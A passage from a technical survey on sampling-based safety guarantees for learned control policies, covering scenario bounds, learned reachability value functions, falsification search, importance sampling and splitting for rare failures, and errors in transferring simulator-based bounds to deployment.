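The targeted training seems to help. The upper bounds fell by more than half, while ordinary training barely changed them, and average rewards also rose. But a policy that may violate its constraints in 15–18% of runs is far from safe.

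The width of the intervals is harder to interpret. Prashant and Easwaran treat a narrower interval as a sign of a better guarantee. Counting failures in 1,000 runs at the same confidence would give an interval at most about 10 percentage points wide, however unsafe the policy was. The first-round intervals are 27 and 30 points wide, so most of their width must come from how the method constructs its bounds rather than from a shortage of data. Counting failures before and after the second round would show more clearly whether the policy improved.

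The guarantee also assumes that the runs sampled in training represent the runs in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial", but their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the reasons why policies become unsafe. A different mix of starts can raise the failure probability 200-fold, as it did when every braking car arrived at 20 m/s. The second round of training deliberately changes the mix of starts, so the fresh runs that any retrained policy needs must come from the starts expected in use, not from the selected ones.

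The autoencoder does not remove this dependence, because it learns from images the policy has already encountered. It can generate variations on those images but has no information about situations absent from training.

### Learned value functions

A value function can also label states as safe or unsafe. Here, V(s) is the largest safety margin that any policy can achieve from state s, so a state is safe to start from exactly when V(s) is positive. If the car can brake at up to 4 m/s², its value function is again g − v²/8.

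Computing V exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. For larger systems, the tool DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate V by penalising violations of the differential equation that V satisfies. The network also yields a policy, which always chooses the action that raises the value fastest. But the network makes errors, so it may assign a positive value to a starting state from which its own policy crashes.

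Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct these errors by demanding a larger value before they accept a state:

1. Set the required value c so low that every state qualifies.
2. Draw N random starts with a learned value above c and run the policy from each.
3. If any run fails, raise c to the highest learned value among the failed starts and return to step 2 with new starts.
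4. If none fails, accept all states with a value above c.

Since every sample is a complete run, the guarantee applies to whole trajectories. A random start from the accepted set leads to failure with probability at most ε. For a car steering around a circular obstacle, Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, which takes 75,683 runs per round by the simple formula. They deliberately stopped the network's training early, and the procedure still finished in four rounds. Repeating the test adds negligible risk because δ is so small.

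This method is sensitive to outliers, because a single failed start with a high learned value can force the tester to discard a large region that is almost entirely safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures and calculate ε with the exact binomial bound. They tested this on a system with nine state variables, in which three vehicles must avoid each other. Lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the accepted set from 56% to 81% of the state space.

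Lin and Bansal also derive the bound from conformal prediction, which ranks the sampled runs by margin and uses the fact that a new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The two derivations give the same bound, and Lin and Bansal prove that the common "split" form of conformal prediction is in general a special case of scenario optimisation. In one test with the three vehicles, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed. Either method then gives 90% confidence that at most 0.021% of the accepted set is unsafe.

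To accept more states at the same tolerance, Lin and Bansal retrain the network on the margins they observed in simulation. They give most weight to errors where the network was too optimistic. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, the accepted share of the state space changed as follows:

| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
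| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

The main benefit appears in the last row, where the original network was so unreliable that no value of c gave an acceptable set, although its policy could land safely from many starting states. These guarantees cover the disturbances in the simulated runs, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

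Smith and colleagues use a learned value function while the system is running. Their drone first checks whether its state lies in a coarse region certified by the sampled trajectory pairs described earlier. If so, it follows the learned policy. Otherwise it places a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary, simulates the policy from 158 random states in the ball, and shrinks the ball whenever a run fails. If the drone is inside a ball that passes, it also follows the learned policy. If not, a conventional controller steers it towards a certified region.

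In 500 simulated races against another drone, this combination succeeded more often than the learned policy or the conventional controller alone. However, the statistical guarantee is modest, because the 158 samples correspond to a tolerance of 10%, and a ball in which 1% of the states lead to failure passes a given check about one time in five. The drone also repeats the check as it flies, at states that its earlier actions led to, and Smith and colleagues state that their tolerances apply to the sampling distributions and not to the states met in flight. The method is also too slow, taking 126 milliseconds on average to choose an action when the drone needs a new one every 100 milliseconds.

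### Sampled and bound-based training

The certificate can itself be a neural network. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) compares two ways of training one for systems with continuous random noise. Unlike B, this certificate has low values at safe states. It is never negative, is at most 1 at starting states and at least 20 at unsafe states, and decreases on average until the system reaches a goal or an unsafe state. The probability that it rises from 1 to 20 is therefore at most 1/20, so the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 95%. Requiring a higher value at unsafe states gives a stronger guarantee.

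The first method divides the state space into cells and calculates guaranteed bounds on the network's output and average change in each cell. Training continues until the bounds show that no cell violates a condition. The second method first trains the network as usual, then samples states and adjusts only the last layer. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so this step is a linear program and the scenario bound applies.

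Kong and colleagues tested both methods on a simple family of noisy systems that they could extend to any number of state variables. The sampled method used a million states and δ = 10⁻⁹.

| State variables | Time with cell bounds | Time with samples | Share of states that may violate the conditions (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 0.013% |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
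| 5 | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 10 | not attempted | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

The two methods ran on different computers, but that cannot explain the gap between 32 hours and half a minute. The number of cells grew from about 7,000 with three state variables to 342,000 with five, while the computation needed for sampling hardly depended on the number of variables. Adjusting the last layer was essential because the ordinarily trained network violated a condition on at least one sampled state in every test.

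The cell-based method certified a 95% probability of reaching the goal safely, and the sampled method gave 99.9% or more. The 95% is proven, but the higher figure holds only if the conditions are also true on the small set of states that the samples may have missed, as Kong and colleagues state explicitly. For the system with ten state variables, at most 0.013% of the states violate the conditions, but the guarantee does not limit how many runs pass through them.

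## Searching for rare failures and weighting them

In the checks described so far, most runs begin from starts where nothing goes wrong. The braking car, for example, crashes from only one start in 4,000. Choosing the starts deliberately can avoid most of these uninformative runs, but the right choice depends on the task. A tester who needs to find only one failure can search where the policy looks weakest and stop at the first crash. Estimating how often failures happen requires covering every way in which the policy can fail, then correcting for the deliberate choice of starts.

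### Guided search

Guided search tries to minimise the safety margin. For the braking car, an optimiser makes small changes to the starting state and keeps every change that lowers the margin. It reaches the corner where the car crashes in a few dozen runs, whereas random starts take 4,000 runs on average.

The cross-entropy method is a common version that needs no gradients:

1. Draw 100 starts and run the policy from each.
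2. Keep the ten with the smallest margins.
3. Fit a new distribution to these ten and draw the next 100 starts from it.
4. Repeat until a run fails.

In the first round, the ten best starts for the car typically have margins below about 18 m, which requires speeds above 15 m/s. In later rounds, the starts concentrate in the dangerous corner.

If disturbances act during the run, the search has to choose a whole sequence of them. The tester can train a second policy to do this. It controls the disturbances, such as the movements of another car, and receives a reward when the policy under test fails. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared such an adversary with cross-entropy search. The adversary drives ahead of several cars that use adaptive cruise control with a lane-changing function, and it succeeds if they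 have an accident while it stays safe itself. In 1,000 simulations, the two methods found these numbers of failures:

| Scenario | Cross-entropy search | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One lane | 528 (3.6 s per simulation) | 104 (7.3 s) |
| Several lanes | 118 (2.2 s) | 155 (7.2 s) |

When there were several lanes, the adversary found more failures per simulation than cross-entropy search, and Chang and colleagues conclude that it is more efficient there. But its simulations took more than three times as long, so cross-entropy search found more failures per hour in both scenarios. The adversary's failures were slightly more varied on three of four comparisons of dispersion and discrepancy, which matters because a few different crashes are more useful to developers than 500 versions of the same one.

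### Why an empty search proves nothing

One failure refutes the claim that every start is safe, and anyone can replay that failure. But even 10,000 search attempts that find no failure put no limit on the failure probability, because the binomial bounds require independent starts from the stated distribution, and a search picks each start based on earlier results.

The policy that stops braking at 19.005 m/s shows how a search can miss a crash. With the initial speed capped at 19.5 m/s, an optimiser that follows the slope of the margin ends at the safe corner of the region and finds no crash. Random restarts help only if one lands in the narrow band of speeds where the policy stops braking, and only about one in 2,000 does. A search can prove safety only if it also has a valid bound on the margin between its samples, as DeepNNC does when its Lipschitz constant is large enough.

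A successful search doesn't show how common failures are, either. If the crashing corner were 1 mm wide instead of 1 m, crashes would be a million times rarer, but the optimiser would reach the corner just as quickly.

### Importance sampling

To estimate the failure probability from deliberately chosen starts, the tester has to undo the effect of the choice. Let μ(s) be the density of the stated distribution of starts, and let c(s) be 1 if the run from s fails and 0 otherwise. Then

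p = ∫ c(s) · μ(s) ds = ∫ c(s) · [μ(s)/q(s)] · q(s) ds

for any density q that is positive wherever failures can occur. The last integral is an average over starts drawn from q, which is called the proposal. Each failure counts with the weight w(s) = μ(s)/q(s). The tester therefore draws n starts from q, runs the policy from each, and calculates

p̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(sᵢ) · c(sᵢ)

If the proposal makes a start 100 times as likely, a failure from that start counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the test approaches p.

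Suppose the tester suspects that the braking car crashes at short gaps and high speeds, and draws half of the starts from the corner with gaps of 49–51 m and speeds of 19–20 m/s and the other half from the whole start region. The corner has an area of 2, of which about 0.1 leads to crashes, so about 5% of the runs drawn from the corner crash. In 1,000 runs, 500 are drawn from the corner and about 25 of them crash. The stated density is 1/400, or 0.0025. The proposal's density in the corner is ½ · ½ + ½ · 0.0025, or about 0.251, so each crash has a weight of 0.0025 / 0.251, or about 0.01. The estimate is 25 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.00025, which matches the true value.

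The table compares this proposal with others, again for 1,000 runs.

| Where the starts come from | Expected crashes | Weight of each crash | Standard error relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 0.25 | 1 | 200% |
| Half from the corner | 25 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 99% from the corner | 50 | 0.005 | 14% |
| Crashing starts only | 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0% |

The last row shows the ideal proposal. Every run crashes and has weight p, so the estimate is always exact. But using it requires already knowing which starts crash and how likely each one is.

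*Safe Start* (2026) also judges estimates by their relative error. For a very rare event, plain sampling usually returns an estimate of 0, which is close to p in absolute terms but doesn't show how small p is. With half of the starts in the corner, estimating the car's failure probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 15,000 runs instead of 1.5 million.

### Capping the weights

The tester's guess about where failures lie may be incomplete. Suppose the car's policy also crashes from a second, unsuspected patch of starts that has a probability of 0.001. The true failure probability is then 0.00125. With 99% of the starts drawn from the corner, only about ten of 1,000 runs come from the whole region, and there is a 99% chance that none of them hits the patch. The estimate is then about 0.00025, a fifth of the true value, and the crashes in the sample all have the same small weight,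 so the sample gives no sign of the error. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single crash with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1. The average over all tests is correct, but almost no individual test gives an estimate close to the true value.

The defensive mixture limits this damage. It draws a share α of the starts from a distribution q_s that concentrates on suspected failures, and the rest from the stated distribution:

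q(s) = α · q_s(s) + (1−α) · μ(s)

Since q(s) is at least (1−α) · μ(s), no weight can exceed 1/(1−α). With half of the starts from the corner, the maximum weight is 2. A test of 1,000 runs still misses the second patch 61% of the time, but a hit now adds only 0.002 to the estimate. As the table shows, limiting the weights this way reduces accuracy only slightly on the crashes that the tester expected.

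Without a cap, the variance of the estimate can be infinite. Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the policy fails in every gust above some strength. If the tester draws gusts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7, the weights of extreme gusts grow so fast that the variance is infinite. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* by restricting which proposals their method can use. They warn that a finite variance still does not guarantee stable estimates from a limited number of runs.

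Chatterjee and Diaconis showed earlier that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the proposal is from the true distribution of failures. For the car without the second patch, e^D is about 4,000 for ordinary sampling and about 40 when half of the runs start from the corner. An accurate estimate takes several times as many runs. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, derive the exact condition under which the relative error vanishes as failures become rarer. They also point out that a test with c expected failures has a probability of about e^(−c) of returning an estimate of zero, or about 5% when c is 3.

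Long runs with random disturbances are difficult because the mismatch adds up over the steps. If the disturbances are independent and the proposal's divergence is only 0.2 per step, D reaches 10 over 50 steps, and e^10 is about 22,000.

### From a weighted estimate to a guarantee

The binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted failures, because the records are no longer just zeros and ones. Dietrich and colleagues therefore adapt the empirical Bernstein inequality. If V is the sample variance of the weighted records and W = 1/(1−α) is the cap, their proof shows that, with confidence 1−δ,

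p ≤ p̂ + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

(The theorem as printed extends the square root over the last term, which the proof does not support.)

For the braking car, with 1,000 runs and half of them from the corner, the three terms at 95% confidence are 0.00025, 0.00013 and 0.0172. They add up to a bound of about 1.8%, six times the zero-failure bound after 1,000 ordinary runs. Almost all of it comes from the last term, which allows for failures with a weight of up to 2 that the sample may have missed.

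A sharper inequality would help only partly. Suppose the tester draws 500 starts from the corner and 500 from outside it, and calculates an exact binomial bound for each part at 97.5% confidence. If 25 of the corner runs crash and none of the others do, the corner contributes at most 0.04% to the failure probability, but the other starts could still contribute up to 0.7%. A guarantee has to cover those starts too, and extra runs in the corner don't test them.

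This limits how useful importance sampling is for a pass-or-fail test. To show that the car's failure probability is at most 0.001, a tester would typically need 5,000 to 8,000 ordinary runs, but about 24,000 weighted ones with Dietrich and colleagues' bound. Weighting needs fewer runs when the bound has to be close to the true value. Lowering the bound to 0.00026 takes about 2.6 million weighted runs or 8 million ordinary ones.

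Dietrich and colleagues also automate the choice of the corner. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives predictions with uncertainty estimates, to the passes and failures seen so far. They pick most new starts near the estimated border between the two, and some at random. They then use a polytope around the predicted failures as the suspicious region. In their benchmark with one car braking behind another, they computed the supposedly safe starts for a deceleration of 8 m/s² and then simulated cars that brake at only 3 m/s². The true failure probability was 0.00845. The gap between the weighted bound and this value shrank roughly as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for counting. This faster rate holds only while the last term dominates, which for the braking car above would be up to about 16 million runs.

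On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, weighting tightened the bound only slightly. After a million runs, with α = 0.15 and a δ of one in a million, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. Weighting helps little when failures are this common, since a million ordinary runs contain over 13,000 of them. The learned region also missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the starts from it.

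### Importance splitting

Importance splitting keeps the stated distribution and multiplies the most promising runs. It suits systems in which chance acts throughout the run, such as a car braking on a road with randomly varying grip. The tester needs an importance function, which measures how close a state is to failure, and divides its range into layers. The variant called Fixed Effort goes as follows:

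1. Start 1,000 runs, and note the share that enter the first layer and the states in which they enter it.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from those states, with fresh random disturbances, and note the share that reach the next layer.
3. Repeat until the last layer, which is failure.
4. Multiply the shares.

If a tenth of the runs get from each of four layers to the next, the failure probability is 0.0001. In the best case, where all states at the entrance to a layer are equally dangerous, 4,000 partial runs give a standard error of 19% of that probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same accuracy. Another variant, RESTART, splits a run into copies when it enters a higher layer and merges them when they fall back. With too few layers, most runs end before they reach failure, and too many layers slow the simulation down.

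The importance function largely determines how well this works. For a braking car, the gap alone would be a poor choice. A car 5 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s would rank as more dangerous than one 45 m away at 19.5 m/s, even though the first can stop easily and the second needs 47.5 m to stop.

Dengler and colleagues describe a similar problem in reliability engineering, where existing importance functions fail if the rare event depends on an unusual combination of waiting times. One of their examples is a power supply that fails only if the backup breaks down before the mains. The quickest route to failure requires the backup to break down twice, almost as early as it can, while the mains lasts almost as long as it can. Counting broken components does not reveal whether this is happening, so their importance function includes the timers. In later work, they also stop runs that can no longer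 reach failure in the remaining time.

If nothing random happens after the start, all copies of a run end the same way, so the tester can instead split the starts by making small random changes to those with the smallest margins.

### Learning from weaker policies

Cross-entropy search and splitting need a margin that measures how close a safe run came to failure. If the tester records only passes and failures, nothing guides these methods toward failures until the first one occurs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using data from weaker versions of the policy.

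They tested two kinds of policy. One keeps a simulated humanoid standing and fails if the head drops too low, with starting poses drawn from a fixed distribution. The other drives a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. The typical humanoid policy had trained for about 300,000 episodes and fell once per 110,000 episodes on average. Testing it for another 300,000 episodes would leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

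Training had already produced many falls, though, because earlier versions of the policy were less reliable. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the training episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 poses, ran the finished policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new poses until a run ended in a fall.

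Estimating the failure rate requires a proposal. Let h(s) be the probability that a run from s fails, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because chance also acts during the run. The variance of a single weighted record is

∫ μ(s)² h(s) / q(s) ds − p²

and it is smallest when q(s) is proportional to μ(s) · √h(s). A pose that always leads to a fall therefore gets ten times as many runs as an equally common pose that leads to one 1% of the time, not 100 times as many. In practice, the tester draws poses from the stated distribution, keeps each with probability √h(s), using the network's prediction for h, and runs the policy only from those it keeps. A wrong prediction makes the estimate less efficient but not biased, provided that the network never predicts a risk of exactly zero.

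The table shows the number of episodes needed. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability.

| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
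| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |

Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours on average with random starts. With the predictor it took 76 minutes, including 70 to train the network. A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused failures during training, needed about 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the policies, because that policy had learned to handle all of those starts but still fell from others.

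The savings for the estimates are smaller, 34-fold for the humanoid and about 14-fold for driving, because an estimate has to cover all failures, not just the easiest one to find.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the safest of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different stages of training. With random starts, 36 of the 50 never failed during the test, so the tester could not tell which of them was safest. With the predictor, the tester could quickly rule out weak versions and choose one more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random starts. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

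The method becomes unreliable if the finished policy fails in ways that its weaker versions did not. The predictor then assigns a low risk to the dangerous starts, so the tester rarely runs them and usually underestimates the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues expect overestimates of risk to be more common, because the predictor is trained on weaker policies. For the humanoid, they also used a network that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any in its training data. As a safeguard, they suggest running an ordinary test alongside, which at most doubles the number of runs.

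They take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor missed no important failures. This is convincing for these two tasks, but they could measure the accuracy only because they had run 20 million ordinary humanoid episodes and 5 million driving episodes, and a tester who could run that many episodes would not need the predictor.

The comparison with older methods is also incomplete. Uesato and colleagues left out cross-entropy search and splitting because their failure signal is binary. They could have used the humanoid's lowest head height during a run as a continuous measure of how close it came to falling, although this height may hardly vary between runs in which the robot stays upright.

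### Importance sampling for a walking robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar predictor to measure whether further training made a robot safer. Its main example of a rare failure comes from a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, on uneven ground. At each step, the predictor scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows and makes the risky ones more likely to appear in front of the robot.

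The estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 per 10,000 runs with the original policy to 1.47 with the new one, based on about 120,000 weighted runs of each. The same number of ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures with the original policy and 18 with the new one. Weighting the runs produced far more failures to compare. Only the original policy failed in 681 matched runs, and only the new one failed in 335. The new policy is therefore better overall, but it fails in situations that the original handled.

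Because the test chooses terrain at each step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. The proposal includes a 1% share of ordinary terrain, which limits the weight of a single step to 100, but the product over two steps can reach 10,000. He and colleagues switch back to ordinary terrain when the accumulated weight has moved too far from 1. A tester could also apply the defensive mixture to whole runs, by deciding at the start of each run whether its terrain will be ordinary throughout. If half of the runs are ordinary and the weights take this into account, no run can have a weight above 2.

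He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, in 50 weighted trials. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%, but the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², was only 12.4, meaning that the trials carried about as much information as 12.4 equally weighted ones. The 95% intervals are therefore wide, at 6.2–16.7% and 1.3–6.6%. They may still be too narrow, because they come from resampling the 50 trials, which cannot account for a heavily weighted failure that never occurred in them.

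### Rare events in language-model agents

Language models choose each token, a word or part of a word, at random, so an agent built on one can fail occasionally even if its instructions never change. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such events for a fixed prompt. They sample from a proposal, which is a copy of the model whose parameters they adjust until the event becomes common. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, because an output's importance weight is a product over all its tokens and can easily become extreme.

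They tested this on two small models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and mostly on events whose true probability they could calculate, such as the appearance of a particular token. On the smaller model, for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of the estimates made with 128 outputs were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computation of ordinary sampling, even counting what was used to adjust the copy.

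For common events, the adjustment takes more computation than it saves. One sequence of three tokens appeared in 0.26% of outputs, and estimating that rate with the method took about 59 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. For similar sequences, the two took equal computation at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30,000.

None of the test events was a harmful action by an agent. To test for an event such as an agent deleting a database, the tester would need a substitute goal to guide the adjustment, such as making the delete command more likely. If that goal favours only some of the ways the event can happen, the copy may hardly ever produce the others. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample cannot reveal this, because the sample does not contain those outputs.

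## Errors from the simulator and the choice of start states

A safety guarantee based on sampling holds only for the start-state distribution and dynamics used in the test, and in most tests both come from a simulator. Importance weights correct for a tester's deliberate choice to sample start states from a different distribution, but not for errors in the assumed start distribution or the simulated physics.

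Suppose the simulated car brakes at 4 m/s², but worn brakes on the road deliver only 3.9. The stopping distance becomes v²/7.8, so a car at 20 m/s needs 51.3 m instead of 50. The area of the crashing corner grows from 0.1 to 0.51, and the crash probability p rises about fivefold, from 0.00025 to 0.0013. A tester who simulates 2,995 cars has a 47% chance of seeing no crash, and would then claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. That bound holds in the simulator but is too low for the car with worn brakes. More runs in the same simulator don't correct the error, because they only give a more precise estimate of p for a car that brakes at 4 m/s².

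### Two rules for transferring a bound

The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is an event, so a rollout that fails with probability at most ε in the test fails with probability at most ε + d in deployment. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) uses this rule to transfer a guarantee from a simplified drone model to a fuller one.

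Under the second rule, if no rollout is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure probability in deployment is at most κε. The factor κ is the largest importance weight any rollout would get if the tester reweighted the test runs to match deployment.

The table applies both rules to the braking car, after a test that supports ε = 0.001.

| Change in deployment | d | ε + d | κ | κε | True failure probability |
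|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speeds between 10 and 20 m/s | 0.5 | 0.501 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 1% of cars arrive at exactly 20 m/s | 0.01 | 0.011 | unlimited | no bound | 0.00075 |
| Brakes deliver 3.9 m/s² | 1 | no bound | unlimited | no bound | 0.0013 |

The likelihood rule works well when deployment makes many start states slightly more common, and total variation works better when deployment adds a few runs of a new kind. Neither helps with the worn brakes, because without noise every moving car follows a slightly different path from its simulated one. The two distributions of rollouts therefore do not overlap, even though the paths end little more than a metre apart.

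The safety margin can handle such small differences. With the worn brakes, a car stops at most 1.28 m farther along than it does in the simulator. A tester who knows this can count a simulated run as a failure if it ends with a gap below 1.28 m. About 0.13% of runs fail by this standard, so a test of 2,995 runs correctly rejects the policy 98% of the time. But the tester has to know how large the simulator's error could be, and can't learn that from simulated runs.

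### How mismatches add up over a run

If the dynamics are noisy, the simulated and real distributions of the next state overlap, and their total variation distance can be well below 1. Rabiei and colleagues prove that the distance between the distributions of whole runs is at most the sum of the largest one-step distances. Over 50 steps, a mismatch of 0.001 per step can therefore add up to 0.05 to the failure probability, which is 50 times a tolerance of 0.001.

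Their drone policy learns in a simulator that assumes the drone takes up any commanded tilt at once. In the fuller model, a separate controller turns the drone towards that tilt and lags behind. The transfer then lowers the probability of staying safe by at most

L(e₀ + βD) / (1−α)

where e₀ is the initial lag, D is the total amount by which the commands change during the run, β is the lag that each unit of change adds, and α is the share of the lag that remains after each step. L converts lag into total variation. If the commands settle down, D stays finite and the loss does not keep growing with the horizon.

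Rabiei and colleagues tested controllers with different speeds and damping, each from 100 start states. Only slow, weakly damped controllers led to failures. For each of the others, 100 runs without a failure limit the failure probability to about 3%. This fits the theorem's prediction that better tracking preserves safety, but it does not test the bound. The simulated drone's equations contain no noise, so the one-step distance is 1 whenever the actual tilt differs from the commanded tilt, and the formula gives no useful limit.

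The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is small when the simulated and real next states nearly coincide. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds it by the spread among simulators with randomly varied physics, plus a term for mismatch that the variation does not cover. If a tester varies the car's braking between 3.95 and 4.05 m/s², the spread does not account for a real car that brakes at 3.9 m/s². The extra term has to cover that error, so someone has to know how large the term is. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between simulated and real dynamics over the entire state space, with a stated probability. Its bound depends on a Lipschitz constant L, so underestimating L can invalidate the bound.

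### Learned models of the environment

A tester without a simulator can train a neural network on recorded transitions to predict the next state. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors add up and grow just as disturbances do. If every one-step prediction is off by at most e, and the closed loop stretches differences by a factor of at most a per step, the error after T steps is at most

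e · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹)

Suppose the braking car starts at 20 m/s, and a model has learned a deceleration of 4 m/s² when the true value is 3.9 m/s². After one step, the predicted position is off by half a millimetre and the predicted speed by 0.01 m/s. After 50 steps, the errors have grown to 1.25 m and 0.5 m/s. A developer who looked only at one-step errors would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy over 50 steps.

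An early remedy was to add the error to the model. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, measured the model's errors on validation data and derived a bound for each state variable. They then computed the reachable states on a grid, assuming that each prediction could be off by up to this bound in the worst direction. For the car, a bound of 0.1 m/s² on the deceleration error would have covered the worn brakes.

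Gupta and Hwang applied this to a simulated ground robot and a simulated aerial vehicle. Both policies were unsafe, although their training had penalised collisions. The method also found the start states from which each policy was still safe, and for the aerial vehicle this set was conservative. However, an error bound from validation data is reliable only where there are data, and a trained policy may steer the system into states that the data do not cover. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

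In *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) keep the simulator. To compute a value function, they learn only the fastest rate at which any action can raise the value. They correct the result with Lin and Bansal's method, which accepts only states whose learned value exceeds a threshold set by test rollouts. This correction covers errors in the learned networks but not in the simulator, because the simulator also produces the test rollouts.

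### Conformal bounds on prediction error

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, replace the assumed error bound with one that has a statistical guarantee:

1. Run the policy in the true environment from 1,000 random starts. At each step, record how far the true state is from the one that the model predicted from the start state alone.
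2. Calculate an error radius for each step, such that a new run stays within all the radii with probability at least 1−α.
3. Draw 2,000 new starts and predict a run from each. A start passes if no state within the radii around its predicted run is unsafe.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the probability of safety from the share of starts that pass.

The simplest way to do step 2 is to divide α equally among the time steps. With α = 0.1 and a horizon of 50 steps, each step gets 0.002, and its radius is the second-largest of the 1,000 recorded errors. Beyond 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give any finite radius. The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error after weighting the time steps. Ma and colleagues use 100 runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the radii. The two versions gave almost the same results in most of their experiments, because the errors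 were similar in size at every step.

The guarantee requires the recorded runs and the new run to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent runs are exchangeable if they share the same policy, distribution of start states and dynamics. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, so the method cannot treat them as separate samples. Retraining the policy or wear on the brakes also breaks exchangeability. If the total variation distance between the distributions of recorded and deployed runs is d, the probability of staying within the radii can fall by as much as d, so conformal prediction still needs a transfer rule.

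Ma and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the radii hold with probability 1−α from every fixed start. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over random starts, and the runs that leave the radii may all begin in the same dangerous region. Subtracting α from the share of passing starts, instead of multiplying the share by 1−α, corrects for this and makes little difference when almost all starts pass.

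In step 4, they use

(share of passing starts − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )) · (1−α) · (1−δ)

With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is at most 83%, even if every start passes. If none of the 1,000 recorded runs failed, the zero-failure bound applied to those runs alone would limit the failure probability to 0.3%, which is a much stronger claim. The conformal method is more useful if the safe region changes after the runs, or as a signal for training the policy, which is how Ma and colleagues use it.

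Ma and colleagues tested seven settings, including cart-pole, lane following, drones and a navigation task with 72 state dimensions. All the "true" environments were simulators. On cart-pole, none of five competing training methods produced a policy with a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. Ma and colleagues' policy had one for at least 50 steps. On the drone tasks with linear safety constraints, two competing methods matched its guarantees, but only because their drones hardly moved.

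### What samples alone cannot certify

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, study whether a given policy reaches a target with probability 1, with no tolerance. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. They consider MDPs with finitely many states, where the tester can sample transitions but does not know their probabilities.

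A certificate that the system eventually reaches the target is a function V that is never negative and falls on average by at least a fixed amount in every step outside the target. Since V cannot fall below zero, the system must eventually reach the target. Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further information, no method can learn or verify such a certificate with a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and δ.

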